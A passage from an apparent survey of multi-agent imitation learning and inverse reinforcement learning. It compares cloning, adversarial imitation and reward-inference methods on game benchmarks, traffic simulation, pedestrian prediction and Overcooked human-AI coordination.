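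The largest value over all relevant deviations replaces $C_{\max}$ in the guarantee for cloning. Suppose that 99% of the recorded feature vectors are (1, 0) and 1% are (0, 1). A deviation that always produces (0, 1) has a value of about 10. A deviation that leads to a state missing from the recordings, but with features (1, 0), has a value of about 1, so the recordings already cover it well.

LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, which queries demonstrators, also explores first and clones afterwards. Its exploring player gets a bonus for features that earlier runs covered poorly, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate task for each state. The number of queries is of order $H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring some constants, and doesn't depend on the number of states. Unlike MAIL-WARM, the method also has a version for games without a fixed end.

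Viano and colleagues returned to the grid race with three sets of features. The first had 288 features, one for each combination of state and action, and the second had 80, based on similarities between states. Cloning fitted the recordings perfectly with both sets but still had a large Nash gap. With the third set, 262 features from a linear neural network, the gap fell to zero without any questions. A suitable representation can therefore make up for states missing from the recordings, but finding one is hard, and a perfect fit to the data doesn't show that a learner has found it. When the learner could ask questions, the first two sets also worked, and the smaller one needed fewer questions, as expected from the theory.

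For larger games they built DQN-Explore-BC, in which a neural network learns the features while it learns to predict future exploration bonuses. They tested it on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and Connect4, with perfect solvers as the demonstrators. In noughts and crosses, it brought the Nash gap to zero while cloning with a neural network did not. In Connect4, where the first player can always force a win, the learned first players won the following shares of their games:

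| Opponent | DQN-Explore-BC | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit the learned player | 21% | 0% |
| Solver with noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver with noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Solver with noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver with noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Solver with noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

Cloning a perfect player thus produced one that won only about half its games against the weakest opponent. Letting the learner question the solver helped at every level, but a perfect first player would win every game, so the better learner is still far from safe against an opponent who trains to beat it. The conditions also favour asking questions, because a solver can answer any number of them and, since the players take turns, neither has to randomise. By contrast, a human driver could hardly answer thousands of questions about junctions he has never used.

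### Very large populations

With thousands of drivers, one driver's choice barely affects the rest. Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, study the limiting case of infinitely many identical agents, called a mean-field game. Each agent responds only to the population's distribution over states, which no single agent can change. They measure success by how much one agent could gain by deviating when *everyone else* uses the learned policy. Earlier methods for these games instead considered a single learner among the demonstrators.

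Unvisited states are mostly not a problem here. When one agent deviates, the others behave as before, so the deviation can't lead them into situations missing from the recordings. The danger is that all the agents share the same copying errors.

These errors have a limited effect if the population affects only rewards, as when crowding makes a beach less pleasant but no harder to reach. With cloning error $\epsilon$, the gain from deviating is at most $H^2(r_{\max}+2L_r)\,\epsilon$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $L_r$ measures how strongly rewards depend on the population. For adversarial imitation, $H$ replaces $H^2$. Apart from the $L_r$ term, these are the single-agent bounds.

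On a road, by contrast, the population also affects where actions lead, because traffic slows everyone down. A small copying error then shifts the population, which changes the effect of everyone's next action and shifts the population further. Let $L_P$ measure how strongly transitions depend on the population. Ramponi and colleagues' bounds for cloning and for matching the occupancy measure of one learner among demonstrators both contain the factor $(1+L_P)^H$. Matching the occupancy measure of a whole population of learners gives a bound that is only quadratic in $H$. For $L_P=0.1$, $H=100$, $r_{\max}=1$ and rewards that don't depend on the population, the bounds are:

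| What the learner matches | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|
| Actions in the demonstrators' states | 2,770,000 × error |
| Occupancy measure of one learner among demonstrators | 276,000 × error |
| Occupancy measure of a population of learners | 3,100 × error |

The three rows measure different errors, and the last is the hardest to make small because it already includes the shift in the population. It is also unknown whether the exponential bounds are tight. Still, the comparison supports letting learners practise with one another, which Song and colleagues introduced in MA-GAIL for learners that can't practise with the demonstrators. In a mean-field game, this means optimising a policy that the whole population will adopt, a problem known as mean-field control. Ramponi and colleagues propose this approach but don't build an algorithm.

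A game with a good state and a bad state illustrates how errors grow. The reward is 0 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, which no agent can leave. A careful action keeps an agent in the good state as long as no other agent is in the bad one. In the version with $L=1$, the probability that a careful agent enters the bad state equals the share of the population already there. The demonstrators always act carefully, so none of them enters the bad state.

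Suppose a learned policy is careless 1% of the time. A single learner among demonstrators has a 10% chance of being in the bad state after ten steps. If the whole population uses the same policy, more than 99.9% of the agents are in the bad state by then. Testing one learner among demonstrators would therefore not reveal this failure.

The paper treats the resulting loss in its simulations as the gain from deviating, although its own definition distinguishes the two. Over 25 steps, each agent's return is about 18.6 lower than the demonstrators'. An agent that was always careful would avoid only about 0.19 of this loss, because the other agents' errors would still lower its return. The simulations therefore show that copying errors can ruin a population's returns, which is a value gap, but not that the incentive to deviate grows exponentially.

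### What an inferred reward could add

None of these methods tries to recover the agents' real rewards. If a learner had them, it could compute the best responses that MAIL-BRO needs, without an outside oracle. It could also plan its actions in unvisited states instead of asking the demonstrators.

Both uses depend on the rewards in states that the recordings leave out, and the feasible reward set leaves those rewards largely unconstrained. An opponent trained on wrong rewards could prepare the learner for the wrong attack. A simulator without the rewards shows where actions lead but not what the outcomes are worth to the agents, so it doesn't solve this problem. Answers from demonstrators constrain the rewards in new states, but a learner that has the answers can also just copy them.

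An inferred reward can apply to unrecorded states only if some assumption connects the rewards in different states. For example, if every driver's reward is a weighted sum of progress, comfort and distance to other cars, with the same weights everywhere, then weights estimated at recorded junctions also apply at unrecorded ones. Viano and colleagues' features play a similar role, but they must represent how the long-run value of actions varies between states. A reward can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces, which could give reward inference a real advantage.

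Connect4 is an extreme case. Suppose a learner knows the rules and assumes that the players care only about getting four in a row, but doesn't know whether they want to achieve this or avoid it. A few recorded games would settle the matter. A solver could then find a perfect move in every position, including all those missing from the recordings. If the learner instead allowed every final position to have its own reward, the same games would tell it almost nothing about positions that nobody had reached. (This is a thought experiment. Viano and colleagues did not test a learner that infers rewards.)

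Connect4 is also zero-sum, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the solver finds. The choice is important at a motorway junction missing from the recorded data, where even exactly correct rewards don't determine which equilibrium drivers follow. Asking a local driver a single question could settle it.

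## Which approach does better in simulated benchmarks?

In most experiments on multi-agent imitation, researchers record simulated agents, train learners on the recordings, and compare how much true reward the learned policies earn, usually among partners or opponents that do not adapt to them. This is simpler than measuring robustness to deviation. Methods that infer rewards have beaten adversarial imitation in some of these tests and lost to it in others. Plain cloning has also had mixed results, coming last in some papers and first in others. Most of the large differences come from how the agents are trained together rather than from whether the method infers a reward.

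### Cloning against adversarial imitation

MA-GAIL's developers tested it in particle worlds, which are simple two-dimensional simulations where agents move among landmarks and can push one another. In the navigation task, three agents have to cover three landmarks. The developers compared MA-GAIL with cloning and with Ho and Ermon's single-agent method, which they applied to one agent at a time while cloned policies played the others. Each recorded episode lasted 50 steps, and the learned teams earned these average rewards:

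| Recorded episodes | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −56.8 | −43.1 | −35.7 | −25.8 |
| Single-agent method | −55.0 | −39.2 | −29.9 | −18.8 |
| MA-GAIL, one discriminator per agent | −50.0 | −25.6 | −24.1 | −15.6 |

The demonstrators earned a reward of −13.5, while random policies earned −128.1. MA-GAIL performed as well with 200 recordings as behavioral cloning did with 400, though MA-GAIL also trained in the simulator.

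With 200 recordings, the single-agent method improved on cloning by about 4 points, and training the agents together added almost 14 more. With 400 recordings, the single-agent method improved on cloning by about 7 points, and training together added about 3 more. This is likely because cloned partners are poor when recordings are scarce, so an agent that trains with them adapts to behaviour that differs from that of the partners it will actually work with.

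The results in competitive games are much less clear. There the developers used 100 recordings and matched each method against cloned opponents. In keep-away, where an adversary tries to stop an agent from reaching its target, the MA-GAIL agent earned a reward of 28.7 and the cloned agent 24.2. In a chase with three pursuers, the rewards were −85.0 for the MA-GAIL agent and −93.2 for the cloned one. Rewards varied so much between the 100 test episodes that chance alone could produce both differences.

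In another test, two-legged walkers had to carry a long plank. The ten demonstrations came from flat ground with heavy weights, but the learners had to manage bumpy ground with lighter weights. Walkers trained by behavioural cloning failed 39.8% of the time, while those trained by MA-GAIL with a shared discriminator failed 26.2% of the time. Adapting to new environments is a main advantage claimed for inverse reinforcement learning, but a learner that only imitates can also adapt to some extent if it can practise in the new environment.

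### Adding a reward to the discriminator

Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL in the same kind of worlds, using 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps each. Both methods started from cloned policies and used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, so differences in their results should come mainly from the change to the discriminator.

In navigation, MA-AIRL scored −47.5 and MA-GAIL −52.8, compared with −43.2 for the demonstrators and −391.3 for random policies. MA-AIRL thus closed 99% of the gap between random play and the demonstrators, and MA-GAIL closed 97%. In a communication task, where a speaker directs a listener to a landmark, MA-AIRL scored −12.73 and MA-GAIL −12.81, both practically equal to the demonstrators' −12.71.

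In keep-away, Yu and colleagues tested one learned player against one demonstrator. When the learned player was the agent heading for the target, it scored −6.79 with MA-AIRL and −6.98 with MA-GAIL, a difference smaller than the reported spread of about 0.3. When the learned player was the adversary, the demonstrator scored −7.37 against MA-AIRL and −6.92 against MA-GAIL. This 0.45 advantage for MA-AIRL is larger than the spread, but it comes from one role in one game.

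Yu and colleagues suggest that MA-GAIL may do worse because its training signal becomes uninformative as the discriminator's output approaches one half. However, MA-AIRL's full signal, $f_i-\log q_i$, also goes to zero once the learner matches the demonstrator. The explanation is more convincing if the policies train on the reward estimate $g_i$ alone, which the algorithm allows. In either case, Yu and colleagues scored the policies trained alongside the discriminators and did not train new policies on the finished rewards, so MA-AIRL's gain reflects a better training signal rather than the value of planning with an inferred reward.

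The advantage is also small compared with how much MA-GAIL's own results vary between papers. In navigation, random policies scored −128 in the original MA-GAIL tests and −391 in Yu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the later figures add up the rewards of three agents. If so, one can compare how far each method fell short of its demonstrators, per agent, with 200 recordings:

| Test | Shortfall per agent |
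|---|---|
| MA-GAIL, original tests | 12.1 |
| MA-GAIL, Yu and colleagues' tests | 3.2 |
| MA-AIRL, Yu and colleagues' tests | 1.4 |

The difference between MA-GAIL's results in the two tests is about five times the difference between the two methods. The choice of demonstrators may be one cause. In the original tests, the demonstrators for the cooperative tasks followed a hand-written formula. Yu and colleagues trained theirs with the same algorithm that trained the learners, and a policy may be easier to imitate if the learner's own algorithm could have produced it.

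### Do the inferred rewards resemble the true ones?

The true rewards are known in a simulation, so Yu and colleagues could check how well the inferred rewards agreed with them. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures linear agreement, and Spearman's, which compares only rankings. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are about 0 for unrelated rewards.

| Task | Linear, MA-GAIL | Linear, MA-AIRL | Rank, MA-GAIL | Rank, MA-AIRL |
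|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away, average of two players | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

MA-AIRL did better than MA-GAIL in every comparison, and much better on linear correlation. But a linear correlation of 0.694 means the inferred reward accounts for only about half of the variation in the true reward. In navigation, MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high during training while MA-GAIL's fell, so the size of MA-AIRL's advantage depends on when training stops.

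A high correlation does not guarantee that the inferred reward leads to the right decisions. For the imperfect stag hunters, the reward fitted with MA-AIRL's model wrongly favours hare when the partner hunts stag. Over the hunters' own play, it nevertheless has a linear correlation of 0.94 with the true payoffs, because the partner so rarely hunts stag. If all four combinations of choices count equally, the correlation drops to 0.33. (This is a worked example, not a published result.)

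A low correlation can be just as misleading. Reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can make the rewards very different. In a deterministic environment, using the value function as the potential gives every optimal action a reward of zero. Recordings of a perfect demonstrator would then contain no variation in reward, although an agent trained on this reward would behave perfectly. The correlation therefore measures how well a method separates rewards from shaping in familiar situations, which is useful but doesn't show whether the reward would work elsewhere.

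Villin and Dimitrakakis tested whether existing methods can separate an agent's own aims from its attitude to other agents. They report that maximum-entropy and inverse Q-learning methods can reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour while inferring their intrinsic rewards incorrectly.

### Larger teams and harder games

Many later methods build on MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL. Tian and colleagues mention versions that add attention, share parameters between agents or distribute the training, changes that mainly concern scale. For example, Jeon and colleagues' attention critic and Tian and colleagues' rotated demonstrations do not change the form of the inferred reward. CoDAIL improved on MA-GAIL mostly by letting agents predict one another's actions.

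The broadest comparison of the main approaches is in the 2024 conference version of the paper on inverse factorised Q-learning (MIFQ). The researchers tested MIFQ on SMACv2 and Gold Miner. SMACv2 is a set of StarCraft battles in which each of five or ten units is an agent with a limited view. In Gold Miner, two teams of two compete for gold. The learners received 4,096 recorded runs per task and played against fixed, programmed opponents.

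Averaged over six StarCraft settings and three Gold Miner settings, the win rates were:

| Method | StarCraft | Gold Miner |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 82% | 76% |
| Cloning | 12% | 24% |
| MA-AIRL | 14% | 25% |
| MA-GAIL | 22% | 27% |
| Fixed rewards with a mixing network | 25% | 28% |
| Inverse Q-learning, agents separate | 20% | 13% |
| Inverse Q-learning, agents' values added up | 33% | 15% |
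| MIFQ, deterministic policies | 56% | 45% |
| MIFQ, randomised policies | 69% | 50% |

In StarCraft, MA-AIRL hardly improved on cloning and did worse than MA-GAIL, so recovering a reward was no advantage. MIFQ did far better than MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL, but inferring rewards doesn't by itself explain its result. All four versions of inverse Q-learning in the table infer rewards, and their win rates range from 20% to 69%, depending on how they combine the agents' values and whether the policies randomise.

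MASQIL gives a fixed reward of 1 for every recorded action and 0 for everything else, so it infers nothing about what the demonstrators wanted. With a mixing network like MIFQ's, it still won more StarCraft battles than MA-AIRL, which does infer rewards. None of these tests measured how closely the inferred rewards matched the true ones.

The ranking was very different in the particle worlds. With 128 recordings, cloning scored −20.5 in navigation, ahead of MIFQ with randomised policies (−24.2), MA-GAIL (−24.3) and MA-AIRL (−26.5). In the communication task, cloning scored −27.5 and MA-GAIL −78.7. These results contradict the original finding that MA-GAIL beats cloning in such worlds.

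Bui and colleagues attribute cloning's good results to the particle worlds being deterministic, but the earlier tests used the same kind of worlds, so determinism can't explain the reversal. Two other possible reasons are a better implementation of cloning and too little training for the adversarial methods, whose learning curves end at 100,000 steps.

A baseline's score can change even between versions of the same paper. In one particle task, two agents each know only the other's target. In the 2023 preprint, Bui and colleagues reported that cloning did worse than MIFQ on this task, scoring −25.6 against −23.0. In the 2024 version, cloning did better, scoring −18.3 against MIFQ's best of −20.5, although the demonstrators' score had barely changed.

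The preprint also left out MA-AIRL on the grounds that it performs about as well as MA-GAIL. The later version included both, and MA-AIRL won 1% of the ten-a-side battles with the Zerg, one of StarCraft's three factions, while MA-GAIL won 31%. Results for one method are therefore a poor substitute for results for the other.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) extend the work on combined value functions in *Multi-Agent Imitation by Learning and Sampling from Factorized Soft Q-Function*. They report better results than their baselines on StarCraft, Gold Miner, the particle worlds and Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of continuous control tasks. Their motivation is that errors compound in cloning and adversarial training is unstable. Like MIFQ, their method does not train a policy against a discriminator.

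### Good behaviour with the wrong reward

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured both returns and rewards for MA-AIRL, for the paper's own method and for MAMQL, the inverse Q-learning method of Haynam and colleagues. The results show how much returns and rewards can diverge for the same learner.

MA-UITD learns from recordings alone. It assumes that an agent's reward is a weighted sum of learned features of the state the agent reaches, $r_i(s')=\Phi(s')^\top w_i$. A second network, $\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)$, predicts the discounted total of these features after an action, averaged over the other agents' actions. The value of an action is then $\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)^\top w_i$.

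Training alternates between two objectives. One adjusts the values so that the recorded actions become more probable than the alternatives. The other requires each prediction to agree with what happened next in the recordings:

$$\bar\Psi_i(s_t,a_{i,t})\approx\Phi(s_{t+1})+\gamma\,\bar\Psi_i(s_{t+1},a_{i,t+1}).$$

This condition ties the values to a reward, because the features that explain an agent's choices must also add up over time.

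Zhang and colleagues used a two-agent version of navigation, a pushing game between an agent and an adversary, and Gems, a game adapted from Haynam and colleagues. In Gems, each player can collect a private gem worth 1, or the two can collect a purple gem together for 6. As in the stag hunt, the better outcome requires the partner's cooperation. The table gives the average true return and the linear correlation between inferred and true rewards on recordings kept out of training:

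| Task and measure | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, return | −22.1 | −28.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 |
| Navigation, correlation | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.94 | – |
| Pushing agent, return | −7.89 | −7.44 | −7.32 | −7.23 |
| Pushing agent, correlation | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.85 | – |
| Pushing adversary, return | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Pushing adversary, correlation | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.56 | – |
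| Gems, return | 0.52 | 2.59 | 2.95 | 3.58 |
| Gems, correlation | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.71 | – |

MAMQL achieved higher returns than MA-AIRL in every task except navigation, but the rewards it learned matched the true ones less closely in every case. For the pushing agent, its return came close to the demonstrator's even though its learned reward had no linear relation to the true one. A high return therefore does not show that a method has recovered the agents' true rewards.

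The Gems recordings contained equal amounts of cooperative and competitive play. MA-AIRL's agents never collected the purple gem, so they missed half of the demonstrated behaviour. Purple gems made up 51% of MAMQL's total and 45% of MA-UITD's. MAMQL's share varied by about 11 percentage points between training runs. With only three runs per method, its return in Gems isn't clearly different from MA-UITD's.

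MA-UITD had the best returns and linear correlations throughout, but the tests suit it in some ways. It assumes that rewards depend on the state reached, and in these tasks they mostly depend on positions. In navigation, the reward network received the distances between agents and landmarks as inputs, and these distances determine how well the landmarks are covered. Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same information, so the comparison is fair, but the correlation of 0.94 may not carry over to tasks where nobody knows which quantities matter.

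The comparison also lacks a cloning baseline. With discrete actions, MA-UITD's first objective is the same as cloning's, to maximise the probability of the recorded actions. The tested policy comes directly from the fitted values, so plain cloning might have earned similar returns. The correlations are better evidence for MA-UITD, since cloning doesn't produce a reward.

With continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues tested only MA-UITD. Its linear correlation was 0.83 in navigation but 0.34 for the pushing adversary, and its rank correlations were all between 0.29 and 0.40. They suggest that many moments have nearly equal rewards, so small errors can change the ranking. They also warn that rewards for states missing from the recordings depend largely on regularisation and the choice of network, and a correlation computed on recordings of the same demonstrators does not test those states.

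### What the learners were tested against

The main comparisons differ in where the demonstrations came from and who the learned policies had to deal with:

| Task | Demonstrations | Methods | Result | Partners or opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 200 episodes, hand-written policy | Cloning, MA-GAIL | MA-GAIL clearly better | Learned team-mates |
| Navigation | 200 episodes, same algorithm as learners | MA-GAIL, MA-AIRL | MA-AIRL slightly better | Learned team-mates |
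| Keep-away | 200 episodes, same algorithm as learners | MA-GAIL, MA-AIRL | Small differences | One demonstrator |
| Navigation | 128 runs, trained policy | Cloning, MA-GAIL, MA-AIRL, MIFQ | Cloning best | Learned team-mates |
| StarCraft, Gold Miner | 4,096 runs, trained policy | Cloning, MA-GAIL, MA-AIRL, MIFQ | MIFQ far ahead | Programmed opponents |
| Gems | Trained policies, mixed behaviour | MA-AIRL, MAMQL, MA-UITD | MA-AIRL far behind | Learned partner |

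In the cooperative tasks, the learned agents worked with partners from the same training run. These partners can share habits that a demonstrator or an unfamiliar agent would not have, so a high team score doesn't show that any of the agents could work well with other partners. In the competitive tasks, the opponents were demonstrators, cloned policies or fixed programs, and none of them trained to exploit the learner.

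This omission matters because the theoretical failures of copying appear only when an agent deviates. Viano and colleagues' cloned Connect4 player, for example, never won against an opponent trained to exploit it. A win rate against StarCraft's built-in opponent doesn't measure this weakness. Researchers could test for it in their existing simulators by freezing the learned policies and training a new opponent against them with the true rewards. That opponent might miss the best attack, but any gain it found would be a lower bound on how much the learner could lose.

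Testing whether an inferred reward is useful for planning requires a different experiment, in which new agents train on the finished reward with other partners or on a changed map. Freihaut and Ramponi's grid test with an added obstacle came close, and it favoured inferred rewards over cloning. But cloning is the weakest competitor in a changed environment because it gets no practice there. The walkers trained by MA-GAIL did get practice, and they coped better than the cloned ones despite having no reward to carry over. A fair test would give an adversarial imitator as much practice in the new environment as the agents trained on the inferred reward.

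## Does inferring intentions help a machine predict and work with people?

Recordings of people don't include their true reward, so researchers can't check an inferred reward against it. People may also not be in equilibrium, since they make mistakes, differ in skill and change their behaviour as they get used to a partner. Researchers therefore measure what they can observe, such as how far a predicted path is from the one a pedestrian took, how often simulated cars crash, or how many dishes a person and a machine serve together.

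A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* warns that models with the best prediction accuracy can behave unsafely or unrealistically when they control agents that have to react to others. A good score also doesn't show that inferring intentions produced it. Showing that would require comparing two learners that have the same recordings and the same view of the people around them, where only one infers rewards, and hardly any experiments do this.

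### Simulating traffic

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* uses an adversarial method to train one policy to drive every car. The data are 45 minutes of recorded traffic from each of two American motorways. During training, the policy controlled more and more cars, up to 100, while the rest replayed their recorded movements. The researchers compared this policy with one trained to control a single car at a time.

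In 20-second runs with 100 controlled cars, the jointly trained policy kept cars closer to their recorded positions, and they collided, braked hard and drove off the road less often. The other policy got worse quickly as it controlled more cars, because it had never been trained alongside copies of itself. Neither policy was learned from inferred rewards, so the experiment supports joint training but doesn't test whether inferring intentions helps.

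Researchers now mostly compare traffic simulators on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Its dataset has about 487,000 training scenes of 9.1 seconds each. A simulator is given a map and the first second of a scene, and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The realism score measures how probable the recorded outcome is among the simulated ones. For example, if a car crashes in 8 of the 32 versions but did not crash in reality, the simulator gave the true outcome a probability of about 75%. Collisions and leaving the road each make up a quarter of the score, and eight other measures, such as speed and distance to the nearest object, make up the other half. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the score covers only selected road users, mainly those with long enough recordings.

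*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) shows how much each stage of training contributes. The model picks each road user's next short movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model picks the next word.

| Training | Realism score, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.7814 |
| Cloning, then practice at staying close to the recordings | 0.7846 |
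| The same, with a stage of reinforcement learning | 0.7858 |

The reward in the last row is the benchmark's own realism score, so the organisers decided what to reward rather than inferring it from drivers. *RLFTSim* (2026) also uses this score as a reward. The gain in the last row is small and fragile. On a validation sample, raising one threshold in the algorithm from 0.77 to 0.78 turned the benefit of the reinforcement-learning stage into a loss.

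Guo and colleagues' adversarial method scores 0.7864, in the same narrow range as the other top models. Most of the leading models are imitation models, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). That paper's own model scores 0.7145 but lets the user steer the simulated drivers' behaviour. SUMO, a widely used simulator with hand-written driving rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the benchmark in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

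Imitation leads this benchmark, but Pei and colleagues' comparison includes no IRL method, so whether inferred rewards would do better or worse remains open. The task also suits copying, because the simulator controls every road user and the target is recorded traffic. The score does not measure how the simulated drivers would react to an experimental car that behaves unlike any driver in the data.

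### Predicting pedestrians

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) infers rewards from the behavior of real people. In its model, each walker has separate weights for reaching a goal, keeping away from others and avoiding effort. The method adjusts these weights one person at a time, as Mehr and colleagues did with merging drivers. It assumes that people walk at a constant speed. To keep the computation stable, it also has to alter its estimate of how random their choices are, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

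They tested it on Speedway, their own recordings from a busy campus crossing, and on five older and sparser scenes known as ETH/UCY. The table gives the average error along the path and the error at its end, in metres. (The averages over the five scenes come from the paper's individual results.)

| Method | Speedway | Five ETH/UCY scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent IRL | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 1.17 |
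| Trajectron++, a neural predictor | 0.29 / 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.40 |
| Expert-Goals, a neural predictor | 0.29 / 0.69 | 0.19 / 0.36 |
| Multi-agent IRL | 0.26 / 0.60 | 0.22 / 0.36 |

The abstract reports a more than twofold improvement over single-agent IRL on Speedway, but in the table the two errors fall by only 35% and 25% there, compared with more than half on the sparser scenes. If the method's advantage came from modelling close interaction, the improvement should be largest in Speedway's dense crowd. The advantage more likely comes from giving walkers separate weights, since the single-agent method gives them all the same objective. The comparison changes both the interaction modelling and the weights, so it can't separate their effects.

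Multi-agent IRL performs slightly better on Speedway than the neural predictors, which learn to reproduce recorded motion without inferring rewards, and about as well elsewhere. The small lead should be treated with caution because Speedway consists of only 20 recorded walks, five in each direction, which Chandra and colleagues combined into 500 groups of three. People in the same group may therefore never have met, and if the researchers split the data by group, the same walks appear in both the training and test sets. The IRL model also defines a walker's goal as the place where the walk ends. If it received those goals during testing, it had information that the neural predictors had to estimate.

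### Cloning individuals and inferring the interaction

A hybrid approach copies what each person does alone and infers only how people affect one another. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (Sun and Murphey, 2025) presents it as a way to learn from few demonstrations. The full method comes from *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2025).

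The learner first clones individual paths, ignoring everyone else. This gives each agent a distribution $\bar\pi_i$ over the paths it might take to its destination. The learner then assumes that the agents are in an equilibrium where each one minimises

$$\sum_{k\ne i}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_k}[\ell]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\bar\pi_i).$$

The function $\ell$ is the cost of two agents' paths occurring together, for example because they cross. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the agent's behaviour moves away from its clone. If the others' policies stay fixed, the solution is

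$$\pi_i(x)\;\propto\;\bar\pi_i(x)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{k\ne i}\mathbb{E}_{x_k\sim\pi_k}\big[\ell(x,x_k)\big]\Big).$$

This resembles quantal response, except that an agent with no reason to prefer one path follows its clone instead of choosing uniformly. Suppose the clone is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and another agent's likely path gives the left an expected cost of 2 and the right a cost of 0. The agent then goes left 12% of the time. In practice, the method draws a hundred or more paths from each agent's clone and reweights them, one agent at a time, until the weights converge. Every step is differentiable, so $\ell$ can be a neural network trained so that the recorded paths get high weights.

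The test has five agents starting on a circle with a radius of four metres, each heading for the opposite side. One is the robot, and a standard game solver controls the other four. After learning from 50 recorded runs, the robot had these collision rates over 100 new ones:

| Robot's method | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Exact game, everyone's true costs | 0% |
| Exact form of the game, costs drawn from the right distribution | 2% |
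| Clone and inferred interaction | 1% |
| Clone alone | 8% |
| Exact game, ignoring the cost of coming close to others | 17% |

The hybrid uses the same cloned model as the clone alone, so the difference between 1% and 8% comes from the second step. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of inference than any in the traffic or pedestrian studies. But the clone alone receives only the robot's own past path and its destination, so it can't react to anyone. The experiment therefore isolates the benefit of taking other agents into account, which a clone could also do if it received their positions. Dong and colleagues' diffusion models did receive them, and their agents collided far less often than agents that couldn't observe each other. A fair test of inference would compare the hybrid with a clone of this kind, preferably among people, because no game solver generates their behaviour.

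The hybrid infers little. The destinations are given and all agents share one interaction cost, so the method does not infer what any particular agent wants.

### Cooking with people

The obvious way to judge a machine that has to work with a person is to measure how well the two do together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to measure this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points.

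The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used behavioural cloning on half the data to make a training partner and on the other half to make a stand-in for people in tests. In preliminary trials, cloning had modelled people better than adversarial imitation. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score as highly as possible alongside the training partner.

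With the stand-in as partner, this agent clearly beat agents that had practised only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. A clone used directly as the agent mostly performed somewhere in between. In a study where 60 people each played with one type of agent, the agent trained against the clone did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents without human data relied on everyone going round in a particular direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way, while the agent trained against the clone could lead or follow.

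Carroll and colleagues didn't infer what people wanted, because everyone received the same points and the agent trained on those points directly. Their evidence supports predicting what a partner will do and planning around it, which differs from both copying the partner and inferring a reward. This approach makes sense when people aren't in equilibrium, because copying them may not be the best response.

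The clone was also far from a perfect model of the partner. An agent that used it to plan ahead got stuck in loops when the stand-in behaved slightly differently from the clone, although planning with an exact model of the stand-in worked well. Carroll and colleagues considered whether training against the clone helps only because its erratic behavior exposes the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens to see whether variety could replace human data.

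Much of the later work has tried to make training partners more varied. Fictitious co-play, a well-known method, trains an agent with many self-taught partners at different stages of learning. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows where this can fail. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent, whose training partners all made onion soup, kept adding onions and produced worthless mixtures. The paper addresses this by giving the training partners different preferences. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with partners that had deliberately different habits scored better with people in one kitchen than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

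In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary both the partners and the kitchens used in training. They trained six agents on randomly generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a final agent with all of these as partners. Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. The final agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the others had trained in both. It had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable.

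Their agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on the partner's next action. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal state whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version. With human partners, the classifier's output loosely tracked how experienced they said they were. The agent acts on such differences. In one situation, it puts its last onion in the nearest pot if the partner is skilled, but if the partner is a beginner, it uses another pot to make sure at least one soup gets finished.

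This is some evidence that a machine benefits from inferring something about its partner, though Zhang and colleagues say the agent represents general skill rather than detailed intentions. Removing the prediction task made the agent worse with unfamiliar artificial partners, but they report no such test with people. They also didn't include an agent trained on recordings of people, so the result doesn't show whether human data would still help.

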